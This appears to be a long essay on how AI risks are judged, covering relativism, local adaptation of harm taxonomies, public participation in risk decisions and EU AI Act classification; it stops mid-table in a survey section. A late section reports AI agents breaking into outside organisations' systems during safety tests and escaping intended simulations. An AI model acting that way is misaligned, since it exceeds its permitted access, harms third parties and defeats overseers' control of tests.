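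The complaint about powerful countries is also a stronger objection to particular lists than to universal norms in general. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines normative relativism as the doctrine that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted a different morality. Anyone who thinks every powerful country should follow this rule already accepts one universal norm. If all norms were relative, an empire whose culture approved of conquest would do nothing wrong by its own standards, and its critics would have no other standards to judge it by.

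### Putting universal norms into local terms

In *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) suggest a way to keep general norms while giving local people more control over what those norms mean. They borrow the term "vernacularization" from the legal anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who used it to describe how communities adopt human rights and express them in terms that make sense locally. The community itself decides how to use the principle and may add to it, whereas in ordinary translation specialists put a finished doctrine into local language.

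Their example is education. They start with misinformation (false or misleading content that gives people false beliefs), which is a standard item on general lists of AI harms. Then they consider what is special about schools. Pupils need to be able to make mistakes safely, teachers' authority depends on trust, pupils learn from one another, and the purpose of schooling is to change the learner.

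With this in mind, they rename the item "accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms" and find several dangers that the general definition misses:

- A pupil who learns from a plausible but wrong explanation may do badly in later lessons that build on it.
- A program that marks work badly may cause a pupil to fail a class, and then to face punishment at home or lose a job opportunity.
- Pupils may stop trusting their teacher or their classmates.
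- Parents and schools may blame the teacher for the program's mistakes.

The same false sentence could therefore do much more damage in a classroom than in a casual conversation. The norm against misleading people is the same in both settings, but a tester who knew only the general definition might check whether the program's answers were true without checking how they affected the pupils.

Kennedy and Vargas Campos admit that this work takes time and money. It also requires access to the people concerned, and groups that researchers have treated badly before, such as undocumented immigrants, may not want to take part. Their own example is only a partial test of the method, because they developed it from academic writing about education rather than having a school community do the work itself.

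They also write that the harms and benefits of AI are "socially and culturally constructed", and they aim for values that are shared but not necessarily universal. A universalist can use their method without accepting either position, but would want to limit it. Otherwise a ministry could adapt the norm against torture to local terms by deciding that beating prisoners isn't torture. The simplest limit is to let communities add harms to the list and spell out what the existing ones mean in practice, but not remove death, torture or hunger.

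## The view that the people affected should decide which risks matter

A list of universal harms does not settle most decisions about AI. Every culture may count hunger and torture as risks, but a hospital still has to decide how many needless biopsies it will accept to avoid missing one tumour, and a city has to decide how many bank accounts it will search to detect one fraud. On the fifth view, patients and residents should make these choices because they will live with the results. If their values differ and argument will not reconcile them, a fair procedure can still make the decision legitimate, meaning that even people who dislike it have reason to accept it.

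### Two mistakes about risk

Shrader-Frechette, the philosopher who called Douglas and Wildavsky relativists, defended a version of this view in *Risk and Rationality* (1991), a book about hazards such as nuclear power stations, pesticides and toxic waste. Local people were blocking many risky projects, and industry blamed their ignorance or paranoia. She divides risk assessment into three stages: identifying a hazard, estimating how much harm it is likely to do, and evaluating whether the danger is acceptable. She thinks two groups misunderstand the third.

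She calls the first group "naive positivists". This group, which includes engineers such as Chauncey Starr, holds that risk estimates are free of values and that one rule, such as ignoring any danger below a certain probability, can evaluate very different risks. Under such a rule, the views of people living next to a waste dump would not affect how its risk is evaluated.

She replies that values enter long before the third stage. Even analysts who don't rig their data must decide which data to collect and what to assume where there are none. Those assumptions can be badly wrong. Geologists calculated that plutonium buried at Maxey Flats in Kentucky would take 24,000 years to move half an inch, but ten years after the dump opened, plutonium was found two miles away.

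In a US study of reactor safety, thirty experts estimated how often sixty components would fail. On average, the highest estimate for a component was about 168,000 times the lowest. Researchers later compared the study with operating experience for seven types of failure, and all seven actual figures fell outside the study's 90% confidence ranges. If the ranges had been sound and the errors independent, the chance of all seven falling outside would have been one in ten million.

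The second group is the cultural relativists, who hold that no evaluation of risk is better than any other. Shrader-Frechette answers that knowledge has improved some evaluations. Shoe shops used to X-ray customers' feet to check the fit, but stopped after studies showed that the radiation was harmful. She also argues that something people construct need not be merely a matter of taste, since people construct promises and still have to keep them.

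Her political objection is that relativism favours whoever imposes the risk. If every evaluation is equally good, a company can defend its pollution by citing its own evaluation. In *How Some Risk Frameworks Disenfranchise the Public* (1997), she compares this to trying to stop murders when nobody ever finds a body.

Thompson and Dean objected that she had misread Starr, Douglas and Wildavsky. She answered that Starr still kept values out of the first two stages, and she quoted lines from *Risk and Culture* such as "any form of life can be justified". That line does sound relativist, though Douglas rejected the label. Her argument against relativism doesn't depend on whether Douglas and Wildavsky were relativists.

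### Scientific proceduralism

Shrader-Frechette calls her middle position scientific proceduralism. In this view, an evaluation of risk is objective if it survives criticism from scientists and from the laypeople the risk would affect, changes when new facts about probability come in, and helps explain and predict both the hazard and people's responses to it. The evaluation does not have to be free of values or certain to be right.

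She keeps cost-benefit analysis because its assumptions are written down, so anyone can challenge them. Suppose a new airport would bring a city $1 million a year more in benefits than in costs, before counting the noise, traffic and accidents suffered by 50,000 families nearby. If that harm is valued at $20 a year per family, the gain disappears. At $30, the airport does $500,000 more harm than good each year. Residents can argue about whether $20 is too low much more easily than about the airport as a whole.

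She wants different groups to prepare rival analyses with their own ethical weights, and the public or its representatives to choose between them. In the earlier welfare example, residents who worry about fraud and residents who worry about snooping would each produce a table. She also wants to give more weight to experts whose past predictions came true. Weather forecasters can be judged this way, but nobody has a track record on rare catastrophes, so she would test experts on smaller failures. An AI developer's experts could first predict how often a safeguard will fail, so that their accuracy is known before anyone relies on their estimate for an epidemic.

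The affected people then negotiate with whoever wants to impose the risk. For this to be fair, she requires several things:

- Citizens get public money for their own experts and lawyers, so that they can bargain as equals.
- People with no conflict of interest run the process.
- Those who impose a risk obtain free and informed consent, pay compensation and accept full liability.
- Nobody can bargain away minimum safety standards.
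- If negotiation fails, scientists and laypeople argue the rival positions at a hearing, and a democratic body makes the final decision.

On this view, the public should be able to decide whether to take on a risk, not just comment on it. As Shrader-Frechette puts it, "Those who bear the burdens have the right to accept or reject the load."

### Robotaxis and domination

A company might reply that its technology is safe, so nobody needs to consent to it. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical Risk for AI*, offer an argument that applies even if nobody gets hurt. (This is David Douglas, not the anthropologist Mary Douglas.) For any risk, they ask who decides about it, who benefits and who is exposed. Someone who climbs a mountain alone may do all three. When different people fill these roles, some of them depend on others:

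| Who decides | Who benefits | Who is exposed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | User | User | A robotaxi company decides how its cars drive, and the passenger gets both the ride and the danger |
| Developer | User | Developer | Microsoft promises to pay users' legal costs if work made with some of its AI tools infringes copyright |
| Developer | Developer | Somebody else | A developer profits from AI that designs surgical tools, and a worker who 3D-prints them has to deal with flawed designs |
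| Regulator | One group | Another group | An agency allows a system that helps some people and endangers others |

Dependence becomes domination when the power is arbitrary, meaning no effective and commonly known rules, procedures or goals constrain it. Douglas and colleagues take the robotaxi example from the philosophers Maheshwari and Nyholm. A passenger depends on the company but has chosen to ride, and the company has to answer to its passengers. Pedestrians and other drivers have made no such choice. They can campaign for a ban, but otherwise the company decides how its cars behave around them, within the limits of traffic law.

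Even if the robotaxis are safer than human drivers and pedestrians are less likely to be injured, the company could still update its software overnight so that the cars pass closer to cyclists, who would have no say. On this argument, the company dominates the cyclists even if it never makes such an update.

Douglas and colleagues think a developer's responsibilities can prevent domination. The developer has to reduce the risks, explain its decisions and accept blame for failures. I think this is too generous to the developer unless somebody can enforce those responsibilities, because a company that meets them only by choice can stop.

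But enforcement doesn't always require the affected people to decide for themselves. A strict regulator who answered to the public might protect pedestrians from arbitrary power without asking them about passing distances. The domination argument therefore supports public control over the people who impose risks more strongly than it supports a public vote on each risk.

### Agreeing without a shared morality

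A fair procedure would be of little use if people with different values could never agree on anything. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that they could, and Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applied the idea to AI. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Reasonable people hold different and conflicting values.
2. Even somebody who had discovered the true morality could not convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning.
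3. Building that morality into powerful AI would therefore impose it on people who reject it.
4. We should instead look for principles that people can fairly agree on for this one subject, while keeping their other beliefs.

Rawls called such an agreement an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different moral or religious reasons. Human rights are Gabriel's main example. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, others because they see them as a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have worked well at preventing misery.

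Such a consensus may be too limited to guide an AI developer. Rights against violence have wide support but rule out only certain actions. Rights to things like health care would give a developer more guidance about what to aim for, but fewer people accept them. Gabriel also warned that talk of a consensus on AI might be premature. People who all demand "fairness" may disagree about whether it covers only how a system treats them or also who gains and loses from it. A real consensus would have to include many cultures, give concrete guidance, and still have people's support after they had seen the principles in practice.

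The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a less ambitious kind of agreement, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people settle on a particular measure without resolving their deeper disagreement. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend such agreements for AI policy when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem can't wait.

They had in mind two camps of researchers, one worried mostly about present harms such as biased algorithms and the other about much more powerful future systems. Both might want scientists to be more careful about publishing research that criminals could misuse. The first camp would want this to prevent fraud and disinformation, and the second to build the habits scientists will need when the research is more dangerous. The two camps can support the same rule without agreeing on which danger is greater.

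### Three reasons for one limit on monitoring

Suppose a company wants AI cameras to film its 200 warehouse workers all day. After some argument, everyone accepts a rule that the software may count the parcels each worker packs but may not film workers, track where they go or record what they say.

| Group | Reason for accepting the limit | What might change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Union members | Recordings give managers power over workers | An elected workers' committee controls the recordings |
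| Religious workers | Constant watching is an insult to human dignity | Cameras that film only the parcels |
| Managers | Filming would cost more than it saves | Staff become cheaper to replace |

The managers expect filming to prevent 30 thefts a year worth $200 each, which saves $6,000. They also expect four people to resign because of it, at $5,000 each to replace, which costs $20,000. The religious workers wouldn't put a price on dignity. If the groups had first needed to agree on severity weights for theft and for being watched, they would not have reached a decision.

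Since the groups share only a rule, this is an incompletely theorised agreement. It would become an overlapping consensus if they also shared a principle, such as "an employer may measure the work but not watch the worker", and each group thought the principle was right. Rawls distinguished this kind of consensus from a truce that each side keeps only while it is useful. The managers are the least likely to adopt a principle because they think it is right. If the cost of replacing somebody fell below $1,500, filming would pay for itself, and they might stop supporting the rule.

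A new device could break the agreement even if nobody's circumstances changed. Suppose the company buys wristbands that detect when forklift drivers are falling asleep. They don't film, track or record speech, so the rule doesn't cover them. The union might accept them if only the driver gets the warning, the managers might want the data, and the religious workers might object to a machine that monitors their bodies. Stix and Maas accept that these agreements can be brittle because nobody has worked out what their limits are.

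They also call them a stopgap, since settling early can cut short a discussion that would have produced a better rule. Vague agreements are worse. If the three groups had agreed only that monitoring should be "responsible", they would have stopped arguing without changing what the cameras could do.

### Whether consent makes a danger acceptable

An objectivist can fairly say that letting the affected people decide which risks matter doesn't change anyone's chance of injury. A robot arm that sometimes crushes people would be just as dangerous if all the workers had agreed to use it. The objectivist can also fairly say that frightened or badly informed people may accept a serious danger and reject a trivial one.

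Shrader-Frechette can accept the first point, because she treats consent as relevant to whether one person may expose another to a danger and leaves the size of the danger to evidence. On the second, she thinks laypeople often have a right to be wrong, as voters do. But they can't negotiate safety standards below a minimum level, and their consent doesn't cover danger to others. She defends compulsory vaccination on the same grounds, because people who refuse it may infect others. Likewise, a town's consent could not make it acceptable to release a model that might help start an epidemic, since most of the possible victims would live elsewhere.

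Poverty is harder to deal with. She discusses people in Oregon who vote for a copper smelter because they need the jobs, although the smelter threatens their lives. She blames society for giving them such a choice, and says negotiation can't correct existing injustices. If she is right, a fair procedure can still leave poor people with worse risks than rich people.

### Deciding who is affected

Somebody has to decide who counts as affected before those people can decide which risks matter. Suppose 1,000 people in a town ride in robotaxis and 9,000 only share the roads with them. If 90% of the riders and 40% of the others want to allow the cars, the proposal would pass in a vote of riders alone but fail in a vote of everyone, with 4,500 votes out of 10,000. Whoever chooses the voters therefore determines the result, and putting that choice to a vote would require first deciding who may vote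 on it.

Facts about exposure can help determine who should have a say. Douglas and colleagues list many kinds of stakeholder, including people whose data trained a model, people who use it and people who are subject to its predictions. For an AI system that designs surgical tools, they name eight groups, from patients to the people who print the tools. These groups need not have an equal say. An insurer has a stake in an operation, but the patient has a much stronger claim to decide. A procedure could start with the people who are exposed and have no power over the decision, and let anyone left out appeal.

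Letting the people affected decide which risks matter works fairly well for a warehouse but badly for a general-purpose model, which could affect people in every country and people not yet born. Shrader-Frechette mostly leaves it to policymakers and social scientists to determine who should take part. Leaving the decision to experts doesn't avoid this problem. An analyst who counts injuries to passengers but ignores pedestrians has also chosen who matters, and may not have disclosed that choice.

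### Majorities and minorities

Voting can also make things worse for the people most at risk. Suppose 900 residents would each gain 1 unit of safety from face-matching cameras, while 100 residents whom the cameras often misidentify would each lose 5. The cameras would win the vote by 900 to 100. They would also pass a cost-benefit test, since the total gain of 900 exceeds the total loss of 500, even though the same 100 people bear all of the loss.

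Defenders of the fifth view don't have to accept majority rule. Shrader-Frechette asks for the consent of potential victims, and for compensation, which the 900 could afford to pay. But if every potential victim had a veto, one person could stop a vaccination programme, so the view needs a rule for when a minority may block a decision.

Gabriel discusses another idea from Rawls that could help choose such a rule. People imagine choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be one of the 100 would be much more careful about the cameras. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would probably want safe AI and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose.

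This reply depends on treating everyone as free and equal, which is itself a moral commitment. In the cultural theory of risk, the people who want public participation are mainly egalitarians, so a procedure can't be neutral between all worldviews. Its defenders have to rely on at least one universal norm, that nobody's injuries count for less because of who they are.

### Consultation as cover

A company could sign a three-year contract for warehouse cameras and then ask its staff where to put them. The staff could have a camera moved away from the toilets but could not refuse the cameras, and the company could still say that it had consulted everyone. Shrader-Frechette calls the usual way of choosing sites for hazardous facilities "decide, announce, defend". When she wrote, US citizens who opposed a nuclear power station at a licensing hearing could question whether it would meet the radiation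 standards but not challenge the standards themselves. Many spent what money they had on lawyers, and often the real decision had already been made.

To prevent this, she requires that participants get money and rival analyses early enough to change the decision, and that someone other than the company run the process. She mentions Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a citizen board reviewed the safety of genetic research and the city council unanimously adopted the board's recommendations.

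But a company that profits from a sham consultation has little reason to replace it with a real one. Critics of negotiation point out that powerful parties will abandon it whenever they expect to do better in court. She answers that a failed negotiation would be followed by a hearing, with public funding for the citizens' side. She also wants federal law to guarantee negotiation and compensation, because without it only people who can afford to go to court are likely to get them. In the warehouse, a similar law would have to let the workers challenge the cameras before the company signed the contract.

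## How well European law sorts AI systems by purpose

Some people locate AI risk in how a system is used and others locate it in the model, and the EU's AI Act uses both approaches. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. A system's risk category depends mainly on its purpose, so the Act is a test of whether anyone can sort systems that way.

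The Act sorts AI uses into four categories. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses, requires openness about some others (a company must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, for example) and leaves the rest alone. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, an organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties.

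### One emotion tool, several uses

Suppose a company sells software that infers from people's voices whether they are angry, bored or anxious. Its legal position depends on whose voice it analyses and why:

| Use | Does the ban apply? | Duties that remain for the user |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre rates the moods of its staff | Yes | It has to stop |
| The call centre looks for angry customers | No | Tell the customers, obey data protection law and make sure the tool doesn't track staff |
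| A haulage firm monitors drivers' stress to prevent fatal crashes | Probably not | Check that nothing less intrusive would work, tell the drivers, obey data protection and labour law, and use the data for nothing else |
| A patient uses a certified medical version in therapy at work | No | Much the same, along with the rules for medical devices |

The last three uses also count as high-risk. From December 2027, the provider of such a tool will have to manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The call centre will have to follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge and keep the system's logs.

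The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that emotion recognition is unreliable and generalizes poorly across people and situations. The second is that employees and students have little power to refuse it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* identifies the second as the main reason.

Only the second reason explains why the Act treats customers differently. Software that mistakes a regional accent for anger will do so with both callers and staff. But a caller can hang up, while an employee whom the software labels as bored might lose a bonus. The hazard is the same but the employee is more vulnerable, so this part of the law fits the view that risk depends on how a system is used.

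A tool that falls outside the ban can still be illegal under other laws. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection law by analysing the emotions of customers and employees on its calls, and ordered the bank to stop.

The exceptions are narrow. An employer can't use the medical exception to watch for burnout or depression in the office, or the safety exception to prevent theft or fraud.

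Some of the boundaries are hard to defend. The ban on inferring emotions at work covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice, a face or a heart rate. A call centre could infer its staff's moods from their typed messages without breaking the ban, although the tool might still be high-risk as a way of evaluating workers.

The law can also treat similar devices differently. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes a headband that reads workers' brain waves to detect fatigue. Fatigue counts as a physical state, so the ban doesn't apply. Stress seems to count as an emotion, so a headband that read the same brain waves to detect stress would be legal only under the safety exception. The law also allows software to detect that a worker is smiling but not to infer that the worker is happy, which gives providers an incentive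 to say their products only detect smiles.

The Commission's 2021 proposal didn't ban emotion recognition at work. Campaigners and data protection authorities asked for a broad ban, and the European Parliament added a workplace ban in its 2023 amendments. The tool's legal category therefore depended on a political judgement about employers as well as on evidence about the tool.

### Article 6 and intended purpose

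Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies to products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift no longer counts, unless a fault in it could endanger passengers. Software that stops the doors closing on people still counts.

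The second way is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses within each area are high-risk. For example, the list includes software that assesses a person's creditworthiness but not software that assesses only companies.

A provider can claim an exemption for a listed use if the system only does one of four minor jobs. These are performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, spotting departures from earlier decision patterns, and preparing for a later assessment. The provider has to document its reasons. It can't claim the exemption for profiling, which means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics.

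Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider classifies the system before selling it, even if nobody has used it yet.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The imaginary rail operator's tool for ranking job applicants would be high-risk even if recruiters checked every application themselves. The Commission requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In the table of influence and consequence that Kandikatla and Radeljić proposed, by contrast, a system's rating falls if people give its output little weight.

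There is a good practical reason for this. A provider can easily promise that somebody will check the results, but can't make tired recruiters check them. The drawback is that a system gets the same classification whether the employer using it is careful or careless.

The draft also addresses AI agents. If several programs together help make a high-risk decision, the European Commission would treat them as one system, so a provider couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring tool into five harmless-looking parts.

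### Systems sold for every purpose

Sorting by purpose is harder when the same chatbot can write a poem, mark an essay or rank job applicants. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose and the system is high-risk. This applies especially when the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

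Suppose a company advertises a chatbot for every office task, and its website shows a manager using it to rank CVs. The company would have to meet the high-risk requirements even if its terms of service forbade use in hiring, because its other material promotes that use. To avoid those requirements, it would have to remove the demonstration and clearly exclude hiring in its advertisements, instructions and contracts.

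This makes it harder for a provider to profit from a use while disclaiming responsibility for it. It also makes the classification depend partly on what the system can do, since nobody would reasonably foresee a spell checker being used to decide who gets a job. But two companies could sell the same model with different marketing, and only one of their products would be high-risk. A provider can therefore change its product's legal category by wording its marketing carefully, even though the model can still rank job applicants just as well.

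The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, but does not appear to have adopted one by early December. Even the final version won't bind the courts, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When a customer changes the purpose

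A customer may ignore the provider's instructions, so Article 25 gives a provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A company also takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

A school might buy a writing assistant whose maker has consistently ruled out using it to mark exams. If the school uses it to mark final exams anyway, the school becomes the provider. It must then assess the risks, write the technical documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements, which few schools could do.

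The original provider must normally help by handing over documentation, explaining known weaknesses and giving access for testing. But under the 2026 amendment, it doesn't have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The statement that keeps the writing assistant out of the high-risk category will therefore probably also leave the school without this help.

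That is fair to a provider whose customer broke the rules, and the threat of these duties may deter the school. If it doesn't, the school is responsible for the pupils' marks even though it knows least about how the software works. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

The ban covers use as well as sale, so a call centre that buys the emotion tool to use on customers and then uses it on staff is breaking the law, whatever the provider intended. Article 25 isn't needed to reach that result.

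### Rules that start from the model

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models don't depend on a particular purpose. Providers must document these models and give information to companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

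A model falls into this group if its capabilities are unusually high. The Act presumes that they are if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs

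6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

and stays just below the threshold. Training it on 18 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and put it above, although it would probably not be much more dangerous.

Critics object that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because training quality and model design matter too, and smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones. They also say that France and Germany lobbied over the threshold to protect their own AI companies.

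The figure has the advantage that a provider can calculate it before training ends, when nobody can test the finished model. Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption, so a provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the group. The Commission can also add a smaller model or change the threshold.

Even under these rules, risk depends on more than the model itself. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a model's reach and its foreseeable effects on society, so a provider has to consider who could use the model and what might happen.

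### A ban that combines purpose and capability

The newest prohibition draws on both approaches. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices. The ninth, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that make sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system to make such material. It also breaks the rule if it sells a system without reasonable safeguards and the system's design, training or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and repeatable result. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system to make such material.

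If users can reliably get an image generator to undress people in photographs, a company may not sell it in the EU without adequate safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and a way to report abuse. This applies even if the company sells it for making holiday cards. The amendment expressly leaves providers free to develop the underlying ability to generate images.

The amendment in effect reflects Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model can't detect consent. The provider of a system meant for making intimate images needs a reliable way to collect consent from the person depicted.

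This rule is harder to apply than a list of purposes, because people can disagree about which safeguards are reasonable and how hard they should be to get around. But if the ban depended only on the provider's intention, a company could evade it by selling an undressing tool as a holiday-card maker.

### Whether the Act covers harm during testing

AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during safety tests in the summer of 2026, and the EU AI Act may not cover what happened. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

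Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Some argue that the research exemption protects the companies. This argument is strongest for a prototype that its developer never meant to release, because such a model may never reach the market.

The Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The companies meant these tests to be simulations, so an accidental escape fits that definition poorly, although one can argue that a test stops being a laboratory test once an agent breaks into a real company's computers. The exemption also gives much less protection to a model that was already on the market when it was tested, because it covers only what happens before a model goes on the market.

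With a broad research exemption, the AI Act's duties would start too late to prevent some of the harm a capable model can do. Hacking would still be illegal, because research has to comply with other laws. A narrow exemption might discourage the testing that reveals dangerous abilities, although a rule about secure test environments would not have to ban any test.

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has asked both companies for information. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

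Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

### The 2026 amendment and its dates

The main effect of the 2026 amendment was to postpone the high-risk rules. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. (The Parliament's research briefing gives 29 May as the adoption date, which conflicts with the Official Journal.)

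| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions, including emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people about emotion recognition, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material |
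| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first standard only in October 2026.

Older systems may avoid the high-risk rules even longer. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules start can keep selling the same design without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. In 2029, the call centre could therefore buy a tool for reading customers' emotions that doesn't meet the high-risk requirements, if the design was first sold before December 2027. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, and the prohibitions still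 apply to all old systems.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real. In Raposo's view, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and the amendment only provided more time.

### Fixed lists and case-by-case judgement

Other legal scholars accept risk-based regulation but doubt that the Act is an example of it, because they think legislators chose its categories with little evidence. The Commission acknowledged when it proposed the law that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on a public consultation with ready-made answers. Parliament and the member states later added categories without much explanation.

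The critics also object that the Act classifies typical uses instead of judging each system. A program that removes duplicate job applications can fall under Annex III because it is part of recruitment, and its provider then has to justify an exemption. But health software that doesn't legally count as a medical device may escape the high-risk rules even if its bad advice could hurt people.

Some systems with obvious dangers are mostly outside the Act. It doesn't cover military AI, and it leaves self-driving cars and aircraft largely to other laws. The 2026 amendment did the same for machinery, so AI safety components in a factory robot will follow different laws from those in a lift. The Commission must add comparable requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, so this need not make the robot less safe.

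Another criticism is that the Act gives little weight to benefits. Suppose an opaque diagnostic program misses 2 tumours in 100, and a program whose reasoning doctors can follow misses 6. EU medical device law allows a manufacturer to argue that a benefit, such as the first program's greater accuracy, outweighs a risk. It is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument, although it requires only "sufficient" transparency. The Commission must consider benefits when it adds uses to Annex III, but only as one factor among many.

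Some critics think the Act is instead too willing to make trade-offs. They argue that any violation of a fundamental right is illegal, however small, so regulators shouldn't rank violations from trivial to serious. If they are right, a better estimate of benefits wouldn't fix the Act, because the law shouldn't weigh some harms at all.

The argument for fixed lists is that they bring certainty. A company can check Annex III before it spends money on a product, and the same classification applies in every member state. If each authority judged each system separately, a hiring tool might be high-risk in France but not in Poland. Providers would also have more chances to argue that their products were harmless.

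An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose 1,000 products fall under a category, 100 of them are dangerous, and full compliance costs 1 unit per product and prevents the harm. A fixed list costs 1,000 units. Individual assessments cost 0.3 units each but miss 10 of the dangerous products. The total is then 300 units for the assessments, 90 for the 90 dangerous products that have to comply, and 10h for the harm from the rest, where h is the harm from one missed product:

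300 + 90 + 10h = 390 + 10h

The fixed list is better if h is more than 61 units. If the assessors missed only one dangerous product, the list would be better only if that product did more than 601 units of harm.

The case for a fixed list therefore depends on how often assessors make mistakes and how serious those mistakes are. A list is easier to justify for software that decides who gets welfare payments than for software that tidies up a database. The Act's exemption for minor tasks is a compromise between the two approaches, but its weakness is that providers assess themselves.

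### What enforcement could show

Regulators could test the exemption by inspecting a random sample of the systems whose providers claimed it. If 2 out of 200 were dangerous, self-assessment would look reasonable, whereas 40 would suggest that providers were abusing it. Authorities in several countries could also classify the same products independently, and frequent disagreement would undermine the claim that the list brings certainty.

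It will be harder to find out whether the list contains the right uses. Once the rules apply, providers will have to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but not those involving most other systems. Listed uses could therefore look more dangerous in the official reports simply because providers have to report more of their incidents. A fair comparison would need other evidence, such as court cases, hospital records and complaints to consumer groups.

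The investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic could produce answers sooner, because the rules for general-purpose models already apply. If the Commission fined either company over the tests and the company appealed, the Court of Justice could decide how far the research exemption goes.

Enforcing the ban on emotion recognition at work could show whether employers stop monitoring moods or just switch from analysing voices to analysing typed messages. It could also show how often the software misreads people. But an employer could respond with a more accurate tool, and regulators would still have to decide whether staff should be able to keep their feelings private from their employer.

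## How far judgements of AI harm differ between cultures

The AI Act applies one set of categories in 27 countries, which is easier to defend if people in different places judge the same uses of AI similarly. Culturalists expect large differences because they think a community's way of life determines which dangers it takes seriously. Universalists expect people everywhere to recognise at least the worst harms. Surveys can partly test both expectations.

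### Traffic cameras in three regions

In *AI Eyes on the Road*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked people in China, Europe and the United States about three kinds of traffic surveillance. The first uses conventional cameras, with human operators watching the footage. The second uses AI software to look for accidents and violations and alert security officers. The third also shames offenders publicly by recognising their faces and showing their photos, names and ID details on a roadside screen. China has used such screens to expose jaywalkers.

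The researchers analysed 601 valid responses, about 200 from each region. Everyone saw a picture and a short description of each kind of surveillance, then marked their agreement with a series of statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Four statements measured perceived risk, including worries about data leaks, errors and misuse. Four measured acceptance, such as "I like this system" and, scored in reverse, "Such systems should be illegal". These are the averages, adjusted for age and gender:

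| | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceived risk** | | | |
| Conventional cameras | 4.21 | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| AI cameras | 4.27 | 4.88 | 4.98 |
| AI cameras with public shaming | 4.46 | 5.44 | 5.37 |
| **Acceptance** | | | |
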